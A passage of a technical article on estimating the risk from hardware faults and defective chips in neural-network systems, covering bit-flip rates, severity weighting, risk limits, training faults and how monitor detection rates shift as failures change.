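| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

The flips were about 25 times worse for programming than for trivia when measured by changed answers, but about equally bad when measured by wrong answers. The programming figure for wrong answers is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.8%. A likely reason is that a program can change in many ways and still work, while a trivia answer is often a single name. Even on healthy hardware, processing requests in different groups changed 11% of the programming answers without making any of them wrong. A severity weight based on changed text would count all of these changes as damage.

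Most harmful changes occurred on questions that were already difficult for the model. Yamamoto and Matsuura had the model answer each question 16 times without a fault, and called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. Fragile questions made up 11% of the trivia cases but accounted for all 204 harmful changes. In the multiple-choice task, they made up half of the cases and accounted for 627 of the 659 harmful changes. Changes in general, by contrast, tended to occur where the model's two most likely next words were almost equally probable.

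An operator can therefore estimate severity partly from the questions users ask. In the trivia test, 11% of the questions were fragile, and a flip spoiled 2.8% of the correct answers to them, giving an overall harm rate of 0.31% (11% × 2.8%). If 22% of the questions were fragile, the rate would be about twice as high. The operator can measure this share without injecting faults if it has a way to check the answers.

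The fourth task tested whether the model still refused to give medical advice. After 11 of the 30 mantissa flips, it refused at least one request as instructed but then made a medical claim, for example that redness can indicate an infection that needs treatment. This happened on only two of the 100 requests, which is too few to estimate a general rate. But it shows why an engineer can't give every wrong answer the same weight, since a false medical claim may do more damage than a wrong quiz answer.

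Scoring rules affect the results too. The trivia test counted "Tamar River" as wrong because the expected answer was "Tamar". When Yamamoto and Matsuura judged such answers by their meaning, the share of changes classed as harmful fell from 59% to 47%. In the multiple-choice task, nearly half of the harmful answers lacked a required closing tag, which a simple format check would catch.

As with a faulty weight, the damage from a faulty cached value grows with every request that reads the value. Checking cached values before each use would limit the damage to one batch of requests.

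### Equal risk, unequal catastrophes

A rare, severe failure and a frequent, minor one can have the same risk. Of the two systems below, only system B can kill 100 people at once.

| | Deaths per accident | Accidents per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| System B | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argue that a single number is not enough to describe such a risk. They define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequences. Sorting the list by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst scenario downwards gives a curve of how likely the damage is to reach any given level. The curve for system A ends at one death, while the curve for system B continues at 0.001 per year up to 100 deaths. The risk formula gives only the average damage, which is 0.1 deaths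 per year for both systems.

Regulators concerned about large accidents can limit how likely those accidents are allowed to be. For major industrial sites, the British workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets such a limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. An accident with 50 or more deaths is intolerable if its probability is above one in 5,000 per year. If HSE applied that limit here, system B's probability of such an accident would be five times the limit. System A cannot cause an accident that large, so it would only have to meet other limits, such as those on the risk to any one person.

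### The case for a sum and the case for limits

HSE argues for limits because a sum sets no upper bound on risk. A pure comparison of costs and benefits can justify any risk if the benefits are large enough, but HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept even at a very low probability. A sum also needs weights, and people may not agree on them. HSE's example is a child's death compared with an elderly person's, for which there is no generally accepted ratio.

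Koopman and Widen add that the sum omits some harms. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, such as by blocking the way. None definitely injured anyone, so a count of injuries would give them a weight of zero. Eleven occurred around one small, disadvantaged district, which a citywide total would not show either. Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a vehicle must meet. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) extends this view to complex systems in general.

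The main argument for a sum is that limits can contradict each other. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with a limit of 1/n accidents per year with n or more deaths. One system has 0.1 accidents per year with 10 deaths each, and another has 0.01 per year with 100 deaths each, so both are exactly at the limit. A regulator who assesses the two as one system would double the limit to 2/n. The combined system has 0.11 accidents per year with at least 10 deaths, and the limit is 0.2, so it appears to use only 55% of what the regulator allows, although neither system has changed. Expected deaths don't have this problem, because each system causes one per year and together they cause two.

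Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, therefore recommend minimising the average harm, which they call expected disutility. This average can still reflect a special aversion to large accidents. If a designer gives an accident with 100 deaths a weight of 1,000 instead of 100, system B's risk rises tenfold while system A's stays the same, but the designer then has to justify the weight of 1,000.

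Limits also fail if they apply to each type of fault separately. Twenty fault types that each cause one death per billion hours would each meet a limit of three, but together they would cause 20. According to Koopman and Widen, car makers usually assess hazards one by one, and ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require them to calculate the total. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks.

The best solution is to use both a weighted sum to compare designs and a limit on the total for each severe class. The following example shows the number of people harmed per billion hours, with assumed weights.

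| | Weight | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries | 1 | 500 | 100 |
| Serious injuries | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Deaths | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| Weighted sum | | 900 | 700 |

The second design has the lower sum, but a limit of three deaths per billion hours would rule it out. If a death is weighted above about 167, the first design has the lower sum instead. If an engineer reports this break-even weight along with the separate rows, readers who disagree about the weights can reach their own conclusions.

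## When is the failure probability a fixed property of the system?

Geissler and colleagues treat the failure probability as a constant of the system that a run-time monitor cannot influence. This is a good approximation for particle strikes on memory, as long as the hardware, its surroundings and the program stay the same. The approximation is poor for worn or defective chips, which cause most of the silent corruption that data-centre operators report, because their failure rates change with age and workload. A monitor can also lower a fleet's failure rate by showing the operator which chips to remove.

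### Comparing designs without knowing the rate

If the failure probability is constant, an engineer can compare two designs by their other factors alone. Let L be the share of failures that a design does not stop. For a single fault type:

Risk_A / Risk_B = (P_failure × L_A × Severity_A) / (P_failure × L_B × Severity_B) = (L_A × Severity_A) / (L_B × Severity_B)

P_failure cancels out of the ratio between two designs' risks when it is the same for both. If design A lets through 1% of failures and design B lets through 5%, with equal severity, A has one fifth of B's risk whether failures happen daily or once a century. The 2021 study could therefore compare repair methods without measuring a fault rate, but judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable requires that rate.

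With several fault types, the rates cancel only if they all change by the same factor. In the following example, design A is very good at stopping memory faults but poor at stopping faults in the chip's logic.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory faults not stopped | 1% | 5% |
| Logic faults not stopped | 20% | 5% |
| All faults not stopped, if 10% are in logic | 2.9% | 5% |
| All faults not stopped, if 50% are in logic | 10.5% | 5% |

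Design A is better only while logic accounts for less than about 21% of the faults. Error correction, a lower supply voltage or ageing can change that share.

The rate also doesn't cancel if a safeguard changes the hardware. A system that stores three copies of a network has three times as many bits that a particle can hit.

### From a rate per bit to a probability

The usual model assumes that every bit flips at the same constant rate λ and that flips are independent. During a very short time dt, all n bits stay intact with probability 1 − λ × n × dt. Multiplying this over all the short intervals in a time t gives exp(−λ × n × t), so the chance of at least one flip is:

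P_failure = 1 − exp(−λ × n × t)

This counts raw flips, not wrong outputs. If λ × n × t is far below 1, the probability is almost equal to that product.

Neutron-beam tests provide λ. *Impact of Voltage Scaling on Soft Errors Susceptibility of Multicore Server CPUs* (Agiakatsikas, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) cites a cross-section of around 10⁻¹⁵ cm² per bit for the on-chip memory of one chip generation. The cross-section is the effective target area that a bit presents to neutrons. Multiplying it by the sea-level rate of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour gives λ = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ flips per bit per hour, or about 104 FIT per megabyte.

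| | ResNet-50, 32-bit weights | Language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 8.3 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Expected flips per hour | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Average time between flips | 10.5 years | 25 days |
| Chance of a flip in 1,000 hours | 1.1% | 81% |

Large networks normally keep their weights in DRAM, which has a different fault rate, so the table shows the effect of size and is not a forecast. For the language model, the exponential is necessary because the simple product would give 1.7 after 1,000 hours, and a probability can't exceed 1.

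If the rate varies in a known way, the engineer can still use the model by calculating λ × n × t for each period and adding up the results before taking the exponential.

### Altitude, voltage and temperature

The neutron flux at an airliner's cruising altitude is several hundred times that at sea level. If the factor is 300, a ten-hour flight exposes a memory chip to as many neutrons as 3,000 hours (about four months) on the ground.

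Lowering the supply voltage saves power but also reduces the charge needed to flip a bit. Agiakatsikas and colleagues ran scientific programs on an eight-core server processor in a neutron beam, at its normal voltage and several lower ones. Upsets in on-chip memory rose by up to 40.4%, while the rate of silent data corruption rose 16-fold. Changing the clock frequency made no noticeable difference.

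The two increases differ so much because they measure different things. Parity or error correction protects all of this processor's caches, so single flips there rarely reach the program. The silent errors probably come from unprotected logic or from several flips at once. An engineer who raised the old silent-error rate by 40% to allow for the lower voltage would underestimate the new rate by a factor of about 11.

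Moving to a newer chip can also change the fault rate and the mix of memory and logic faults. *The impact of new technology on soft error rates* reports on neutron tests at the computer company Oracle. The error rate per memory bit fell as chip features shrank from 180 to 65 nanometres, but the trend reversed at 40 nanometres. The rate in flip-flops, the circuits that hold single bits within the logic, was still falling at 28 nanometres.

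The effect of temperature is less clear. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) used electromagnetic pulses to cause faults in a small AI accelerator. When the device got hot, it lowered its clock frequency to cool down, and fault rates became noticeably more variable. The researchers added a fan to prevent this, so their main results don't show how the fault rate depends on temperature.

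A constant rate also presupposes that nobody causes faults on purpose, because an attacker can choose when and where they occur.

### Why error correction makes independence matter

Error-correcting memory (ECC) cannot repair two flips in the same protected group, which typically consists of 64 data bits and 8 check bits. If flips are independent, the chance of this is about:

P(two flips in a group) ≈ (72 × λ × t)² / 2

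At the rate calculated above, this adds up to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for all of ResNet-50's weights after 10,000 hours without a correction or reload. Without ECC, the expected number of flips in that time would be about 0.1.

Uncorrectable errors are far more common in practice than independent double flips can explain. The 72 memory errors that interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training amount to one per 295,000 GPU-hours, or a 3.4% chance per GPU in 10,000 hours. Each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, roughly 800 times what ResNet-50's weights need, but even with that much memory, the chance of an independent double flip would be less than one in a million. Nearly all of these errors must therefore have other causes, such as memory defects or single events that damage several bits.

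ECC also misses some faults. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that it cannot detect errors that occur during a calculation or on an unprotected connection, and that it is ineffective against three or more flips. Lei and colleagues also found that ECC had missed a single flipped bit, the basic kind of error it is meant to catch, in a 32-bit value stored on one of ByteDance's GPUs.

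### The same chip, different networks

The raw fault rate belongs to the hardware. The rate of wrong outputs also depends on the network, its number format and its input.

Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, ran six image transformers in the same neutron beam on a small Google chip for 8-bit networks. One standard transformer, ViT-16, had five times the failure rate of a smaller version, ViT-8. But in another family of three transformers, the rate did not depend on size, although the largest was about 2.6 times as big as the smallest.

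The failure probability also depends on what counts as a failure. Coelho and colleagues found the highest error rate in the transformer layers, but errors in the patch embedding, which turns pieces of the image into lists of numbers, were more likely to change the label. *Reliability of Google's Tensor Processing Units for Embedded Applications* reported earlier beam tests on the same type of chip, in which most errors altered the output only slightly and did not change what the network recognised.

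The number format can matter even more on a defective chip. Zheng and colleagues examined four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication. Each failed with 32-bit numbers, 64-bit numbers or both, but all four gave correct results with the two 16-bit formats. The same GPU may therefore seem to work in one program and fail constantly in another.

The failure probability also depends on the values in a calculation. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied bit flips in gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each weight. Small gradients have more zeros in the exponent, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them than to shrink them.

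Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the gradients by a power of two during the calculation. Without this scaling, flipping the exponent bit worth 8 turns a gradient of 0.001 into 0.256. If the program first multiplies the gradient by 1,024, that bit is already 1, and the flip turns 1.024 into 0.004. After the program divides by 1,024, the gradient is close to zero, which does much less harm than one that is 256 times too large. Scaling reduces the number of harmful bit flips, even though the hardware flips just as many bits as before.

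### Defective and ageing chips

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) drew attention to a different source of errors by tracing missing rows in a database to a defective processor in one of the company's data centres. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), by Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues at Google, reports that for every type of computing chip in data centres, at least ten times as many defective chips pass factory tests as the industry's targets allow.

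A fleet's average failure rate can be a poor estimate of any one chip's rate. Suppose one GPU in 1,000 is defective and gives a wrong result in 1% of its tasks, while the others make no errors. The average is one wrong result per 100,000 tasks. If every GPU had this failure rate, about 9.5% of them would give at least one wrong result in 10,000 tasks. In fact, only the defective 0.1% do, and each of them gives about 100 wrong results.

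Real incidents cluster in the same way. The 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues recorded occurred on only 13 GPUs, in training jobs that used around 10,000. If the incidents had struck GPUs at random, the chance of at least one GPU being hit twice would have been about 1.5%. The researchers could also reproduce every incident on the GPU where it occurred, so the causes were not temporary disturbances such as cosmic rays.

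Restarting a faulty GPU may only hide the problem for a while. One GPU with a memory fault passed every offline test after a restart, but the same fault came back a month later.

Ageing and hidden defects can also turn healthy machines into faulty ones during a long training job, as *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, from Amazon, describes. Zheng and colleagues recorded when errors first appeared on 23 defective GPUs and detected a quarter of the cases before deployment. The table compares the timing of the rest with the timing expected from a constant rate over one year.

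| Time after deployment | Share of cases | Share at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | 33% | 17% |
| Third to sixth month | 13% | 33% |
| Later, mostly around one year | 53% | 50% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute this pattern to wear. According to the GPU vendor's analysis, heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. The early cases could equally be manufacturing defects that the tests missed, as Mitra and colleagues describe. The percentages represent only about 17 GPUs, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Errors usually became more frequent once a GPU had started to fail, which matters more for a safety estimate than the shape of the curve. A rate measured on new hardware may be too low for the same hardware a year later.

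### When monitoring changes the rate

As Geissler and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot stop neutrons from flipping bits, but it can identify defective chips that need replacing. Lei and colleagues recorded 13 incidents in the first half of their deployment and 5 in the second, as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs.

The numbers alone are only modest evidence of an improvement. If the incident rate had been constant and both halves had covered the same number of GPU-hours, there would have been about a 5% chance of 13 or more of the 18 incidents falling in the first half. Stronger evidence is that the incidents recurred on the same GPUs, so removing those GPUs must have prevented some later errors.

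Monitoring a chip in use can also change its error rate. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed measurements to a program running on two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the extra work altered the timing of the calculations that triggered the faults. A failure probability measured this way may therefore be lower than in normal operation.

### Faults that recur during training

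The risk formula multiplies the failure probability by factors that do not depend on it, so twice as many failures should cause twice as much harm. This is reasonable when each fault affects a separate image, but in training, faults can build on each other because each step starts from the weights left by the previous one.

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied this with permanent defects. They simulated defects in the circuit design of an Nvidia H100 GPU, recorded the resulting error patterns, and inserted them into 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 language models. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which behaved as if it were defective. The researchers set the defect to cause errors in between 0.1% and 100% of training steps, depending on the run.

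Between 57% and 76% of the runs produced a model whose perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was within 1% of normal. Errors in up to 1% of the steps did not measurably change perplexity, but errors in 5% or more did. The harm was therefore not proportional to the number of faults, so an engineer cannot estimate the harm at a low fault rate by scaling down the harm measured at a high one.

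The number format affected how a run failed. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

| Format | Normal perplexity | Changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 had the most failures overall but the fewest silent ones. It is the safest choice if a crash only wastes time, and the worst if the aim is to finish as many runs as possible.

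A model with normal perplexity can still be damaged. Tyagi and colleagues gave some of the larger models two language tests, and even those with near-normal perplexity did worse than models trained without faults.

Transient faults can leave lasting damage too. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values in 1% of the training steps of two small language models. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words, caused only a small immediate change in the loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce. Yet by the end of training, they had caused the largest deviation of any errors in the forward calculation. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest repeating the latest training step when a monitor detects a suspicious update, so that the error does not become part of the model.

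### One pulse, thousands of wrong answers

Kučerák and colleagues tested Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB accelerator that runs image networks. In each of their main tests, they loaded a network, had the device classify 512 images and applied one electromagnetic pulse, either during the classification or one second before it began. They ran 256 tests per network for each timing.

| Network | Time of pulse | No clear change | Slightly less accurate | Collapsed until reload | Device failed |
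|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | During | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | During | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | Before | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Before | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | Before | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

After a collapse, accuracy stayed below 5% for all remaining images, but the device reported no error. In about half of the collapses the researchers examined in detail, the device gave every image the same label. Reloading the network restored normal accuracy every time.

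These percentages come from a single device, with pulses aimed at one of its weak spots, so they are not failure rates for everyday use. When the researchers applied pulses at 2,750 random positions before classification, only three clearly caused a collapse. The tests do show that a single disturbance can ruin every later answer, even if it occurs while the device is idle.

A failure probability per inference, or per input the network processes, cannot describe a collapse that lasts until the next reload. Suppose a network processes 30 camera images per second, and a disturbance causes a collapse once in a million hours. The network then gets every image wrong until the next reload. If the disturbance is equally likely at any time, the collapse lasts half a reload interval on average.

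| Reload interval | Average length of collapse | Wrong images per collapse | Share of all images that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 54,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 1.3 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 hours | 500 hours | 54 million | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The error rate per image changes by a factor of 1,000 even though the hardware and the disturbance rate stay the same, so it depends partly on the maintenance schedule.

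After a collapse, nearly every frame is wrong, so tracking objects over several frames gives almost no protection. With daily reloads, the chance that ten given frames are all wrong is close to 10⁻⁵. A rate per image could also lead readers to assume that errors are independent, in which case the chance would be about 10⁻⁴⁹ and tracking would filter the errors out.

Kučerák and colleagues recommend classifying a stored test image at regular intervals and reloading the network if the image is misclassified. This check would shorten a collapse but would not change how often disturbances occur. Checking the network only when it loads would miss any later fault.

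### Choosing the unit of exposure

The best unit depends on what the fault affects and how long it lasts.

| Fault | Unit for the failure probability | Additional information |
|---|---|---|
| Flip in a stored weight | Hour with the network in memory | Time until reload, inputs per hour |
| Flip in an intermediate value | Hour of computation | Inputs per hour |
| Defective chip | Chip | Error rate on that chip, its age and workload |
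| Fault during training | Training run | How often the fault recurs, and when it begins |

For a weight fault, multiplying the hourly fault rate by the average time until reload gives the share of time the network has a corrupted weight. Multiplying that share by the share of inputs the fault affects gives the error rate per input. Calculating the fault rate from the error rate per input requires knowing how long faults last.

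Simple conversions can also introduce errors. Coelho and colleagues equate 60 seconds in their neutron beam with 1,844 years of natural exposure. They tested their networks for 266 hours and report the equivalent natural exposure as more than 258 billion years. By their own conversion, it should be about 29 million years, or 258 billion hours.

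## Do detection and severity stay the same when the failures change?

Detection and severity usually change when the failures change. A monitor catches some kinds of failure more easily than others, so its overall detection rate depends on how common each kind is. If an engineer removes the failures that are easy to detect, the detection rate falls even though the monitor is the same, and the average severity can change too. Multiplying averages, or factors measured before the last update, can therefore make the risk look several times too low.

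### How averages hide the worst failures

Suppose a network suffers two kinds of harmful fault. The common kind is a single bit flip in memory, and the rare kind is a defect in the chip's logic that wipes out half of a layer's output. We measure failure probability as the number of faults per year that would cause a wrong output, and assume the system stops every failure the monitor detects.

| | Common faults | Rare faults |
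|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Detected | 99% | 20% |
| Severity | 1 | 100 |
| Undetected risk | 0.09 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0009 | 0.01 × 0.80 × 100 = 0.80 |

The total risk is about 0.80, nearly all of it from the rare faults. Calculating the risk from averages gives only about an eighth of that. The overall failure probability is 0.10, the monitor misses 8.9% of all failures, and the average severity is 10.9, so the product is 0.10 × 0.089 × 10.9 ≈ 0.097.

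Each average is correct, but the product is wrong because the monitor mostly misses the severe failures. The average severity is 10.9 over all failures and 90 over the missed ones. In general:

average of (miss rate × severity) = average miss rate × average severity + covariance

The covariance measures whether the monitor tends to miss severe failures more often than mild ones. Here the total risk is 8.01, of which the product of averages accounts for 0.97 and the covariance for 7.04. The product of averages can also overstate the risk. If the monitor detected 20% of the common faults and 99% of the rare ones, the true risk would be 0.082, but the product of averages would be 0.79.

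Now suppose the engineer installs error-correcting memory, which removes nine tenths of the common faults and none of the rare ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| Detection rate | 91.1% | 57.4% |
| Average severity | 10.9 | 53.1 |
| Undetected risk, summed by type | 0.8009 | 0.8001 |

If the engineer updates only the failure probability and keeps the old averages, the calculated risk falls by 81%, but the true risk falls by 0.1%.

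### Why a better car can have a worse safety driver

Koopman and Osyk, whose work on road tests the formula draws on, had already argued that its factors depend on each other. In their view, the human supervisor of a self-driving car finds it harder to keep the car safe as the automation improves, because rare failures give people little reason to stay alert. They distinguish five regions:

1. The automation fails often and dangerously, for example by trying to leave the road every few seconds. The supervisor should end the test, and such a car doesn't belong on public roads.
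2. It fails moderately often. The supervisor expects trouble and is likely to stay alert, so the main dangers are a wrong response and eventual fatigue.
3. It fails infrequently. The supervisor may lose focus and react too late or wrongly.
4. It fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures in time to alert the supervisor. Even a rather inattentive person can then cope.
5. It essentially never fails. The supervisor is there only in case this expectation is wrong.

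The supervisor becomes less reliable from the first region to the fifth, but Koopman and Osyk consider the third the most dangerous. They call it the "valley of degraded supervision". The following invented figures show how such a valley can arise.

| Automation fails once every | Share the supervisor mishandles | Combined system fails once every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 miles |
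| 1,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 50,000 miles |
| 1,000,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 2,000,000 miles |

From the first row to the second, the automation's failure rate falls by a factor of 100, but the combined system becomes half as safe. The combined system becomes less safe whenever the share of mishandled failures grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks.

Koopman and Osyk's curves are also hypothetical illustrations of the argument and don't come from measurements of drivers. The practical advice is for developers not to relax supervision as a car matures, and to revise the safety case as its failure rate falls.

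### What experiments on attention have found

Psychologists have measured a similar effect in people who search images for rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Per 1,000 images, that means 35 missed targets in the first case and 3 in the second, where a constant miss rate would have predicted 0.7. Rarity made people about four times as likely to miss a target, but they still missed far fewer in total, so the experiment shows that detection depends on how common the targets are but does not show the valley.

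When hazards are rare, people miss a larger share of them, including the most dangerous ones. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined two sets of data on the same dashboard-camera videos. In one, drivers watched clips lasting a third of a second and decided whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. In the other, 48 different drivers rated how dangerous each clip was. Among drivers who were told after each clip whether they were right, the share of the most dangerous quarter of hazards that they missed was at least twice as high when 4% of clips contained a hazard as when 50% did. The overall effect of rarity was smaller without this feedback.

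*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects does not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that the pooled estimate is somewhat too high.

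The evidence is more mixed for people monitoring an automated system than for people searching images. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still did worse than people who did the task by hand. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored it for malfunctions. They were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it switched between low and high every ten minutes. Detection may therefore depend on how predictable the system's reliability is, as well as on how often it fails.

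Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, had 193 people choose vehicles for missions with the help of a program that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. People made more accurate decisions with the more reliable program but were also more inclined to accept its wrong advice. Showing them more of the program's reasoning did not solve this problem.

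Results from studies of real cars are mixed. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes a test of four production cars in which drivers' vigilance declined more when the car steered and controlled its speed than when they drove themselves. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* observed drivers using the same kind of automation and, with a strong comparison to manual driving, found less fatigue than some earlier research had suggested. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered about as much with reliable automation as with unreliable automation.

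The experiments support the claim that people miss a larger share of rare failures. They do not show at what failure rate a safety driver becomes dangerous, or whether the car and driver together ever get worse as the car improves.

### A robot with fewer failures that are harder to see

Automatic monitors don't get bored, but their detection rates can still fall. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that places a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged from the final picture of each attempt whether the robot had succeeded. The model, its instructions and the camera stayed the same throughout.

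The researchers trained the robot's policy, the rule that determines its movements, only on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes. The judge's verdicts did not affect training, so the robot could not learn to fool the judge. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times and compared the policy during its five rounds of training with an untrained one. They focused on "hovers", in which the robot holds the cube above the tray floor instead of releasing it.

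| | Untrained policy | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9% | 1.75% |
| Hovers that the judge accepts as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.86% |

If the judge's miss rate had stayed at 31.1%, the judge would have accepted hovers in 1.75% × 31.1% ≈ 0.54% of attempts. It actually accepted them in 0.86%, about 1.6 times as many. Missed hovers still fell by a factor of almost six after training, but they would have fallen by a factor of nine if the miss rate had stayed constant.

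The judge's errors depend on how high the robot holds the cube. The camera is low and in front of the tray, so the rim hides the gap under a cube that is almost touching the floor. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training removed more of the high hovers than the low ones, so the share below the rim rose from 31% to 53%.

Part of the effect comes from the training method. When Guan and colleagues refitted the policy to all attempts, good and bad, its success rate stayed the same but the judge's miss rate rose to 41.4%. This accounts for 10 of the 19 percentage points by which the miss rate rose in the main result. The policy also uses the same height settings for releasing and holding the cube, so learning to release it lower probably lowers the remaining hovers too. A robot controlled by a neural network might not link the two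 heights. The main result covers one task, one judge and one camera position, and the 95% interval for the rise in the miss rate is 10 to 28 percentage points.

The effect can be much larger if the monitor also selects the training data. In another version of the tray task, a smaller model chose which attempts the policy learned from. After training, the robot left the cube on the table behind the tray in 15.4% of attempts. The figure was 1.2% when the researchers kept the number of errors in each round the same but assigned them to attempts at random. The robot had learned the failures that the model mistook for successes. The researchers ran this comparison in eight settings and found a clear difference in four.

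### A safer controller in a less safe car

In the robot experiment, the better policy still led to fewer missed failures. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found a case where a better controller led to more crashes.

Terrosi and colleagues call a common shortcut for estimating a car's crash rate "illusory" because a safety monitor's coverage, the share of crashes it prevents, depends on the controller. Measuring a safe car's crash rate directly takes an enormous amount of driving. It is much easier to measure how often the controller gets into danger, measure the monitor's coverage separately, and multiply the danger rate by the share of crashes the monitor fails to prevent. If the controller causes a dangerous situation once in 10,000 km and the monitor prevents 99% of the resulting crashes, the shortcut gives an estimate of one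 crash per million kilometres.

To test this, the researchers trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training. A separate monitor, which did not learn, measured the distance to obstacles with a laser scanner and braked when a collision was close. The researchers ran each version of the network through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the recorded drives with the monitor to see which crashes it would have prevented. The table compares the second and fifth versions, averaged over four levels of traffic.

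| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Crashes prevented by the monitor | 74.5% | 58.3% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 31% less often than the second. With the monitor, it crashed 13% more often than the second, because a larger share of its crashes were of a kind the monitor could not prevent. An engineer who combined the fifth version's crash rate with the coverage measured on the second would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual rate.

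The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, so these numbers are not evidence about real vehicles. Terrosi and colleagues offer them as proof that the problem can occur and make no claim about how common it is. The fifth version was safer than the first in all traffic conditions, with or without the monitor, so training helped overall. The replay method excluded crashes caused by false alarms. Including them could make the problem worse, for example if a controller learned bold but safe manoeuvres that triggered the monitor to brake.

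### When miss rates can be multiplied

Engineers often put two safeguards in a row and multiply their miss rates. If each misses 10% of failures, the pair should miss 1%. The rule that always holds is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The simple product is correct only if the second safeguard works as well on failures that got past the first as it does on failures in general.

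Two detectors can violate this condition without influencing each other. For example, each detector might miss 91% of failures in its bad conditions, which apply to 10% of failures, and 1% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 10%. The two detectors err independently under any given conditions.

| Bad conditions | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| Fog for both detectors | 8.3% |
| Fog for one, low sun for the other | 0.19% |
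| Simple product of the miss rates | 1% |

The probability that two detectors both miss a failure is eight times the product of their individual miss rates if both fail in fog, but a fifth of that product if they have different weaknesses. A designer therefore gains more from a second safeguard that works differently than from one that is slightly more accurate.

In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini distinguishes random hardware faults from systematic failures. Much of the analysis of random faults can assume independence, for example when cosmic rays hit two separate memory chips. Systematic failures come from software bugs or imperfect learning and are likely in particular situations. Nobody knows exactly which situations these are for each part of a system, or how far they overlap, so assuming independence and multiplying the parts' failure probabilities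 isn't justified.

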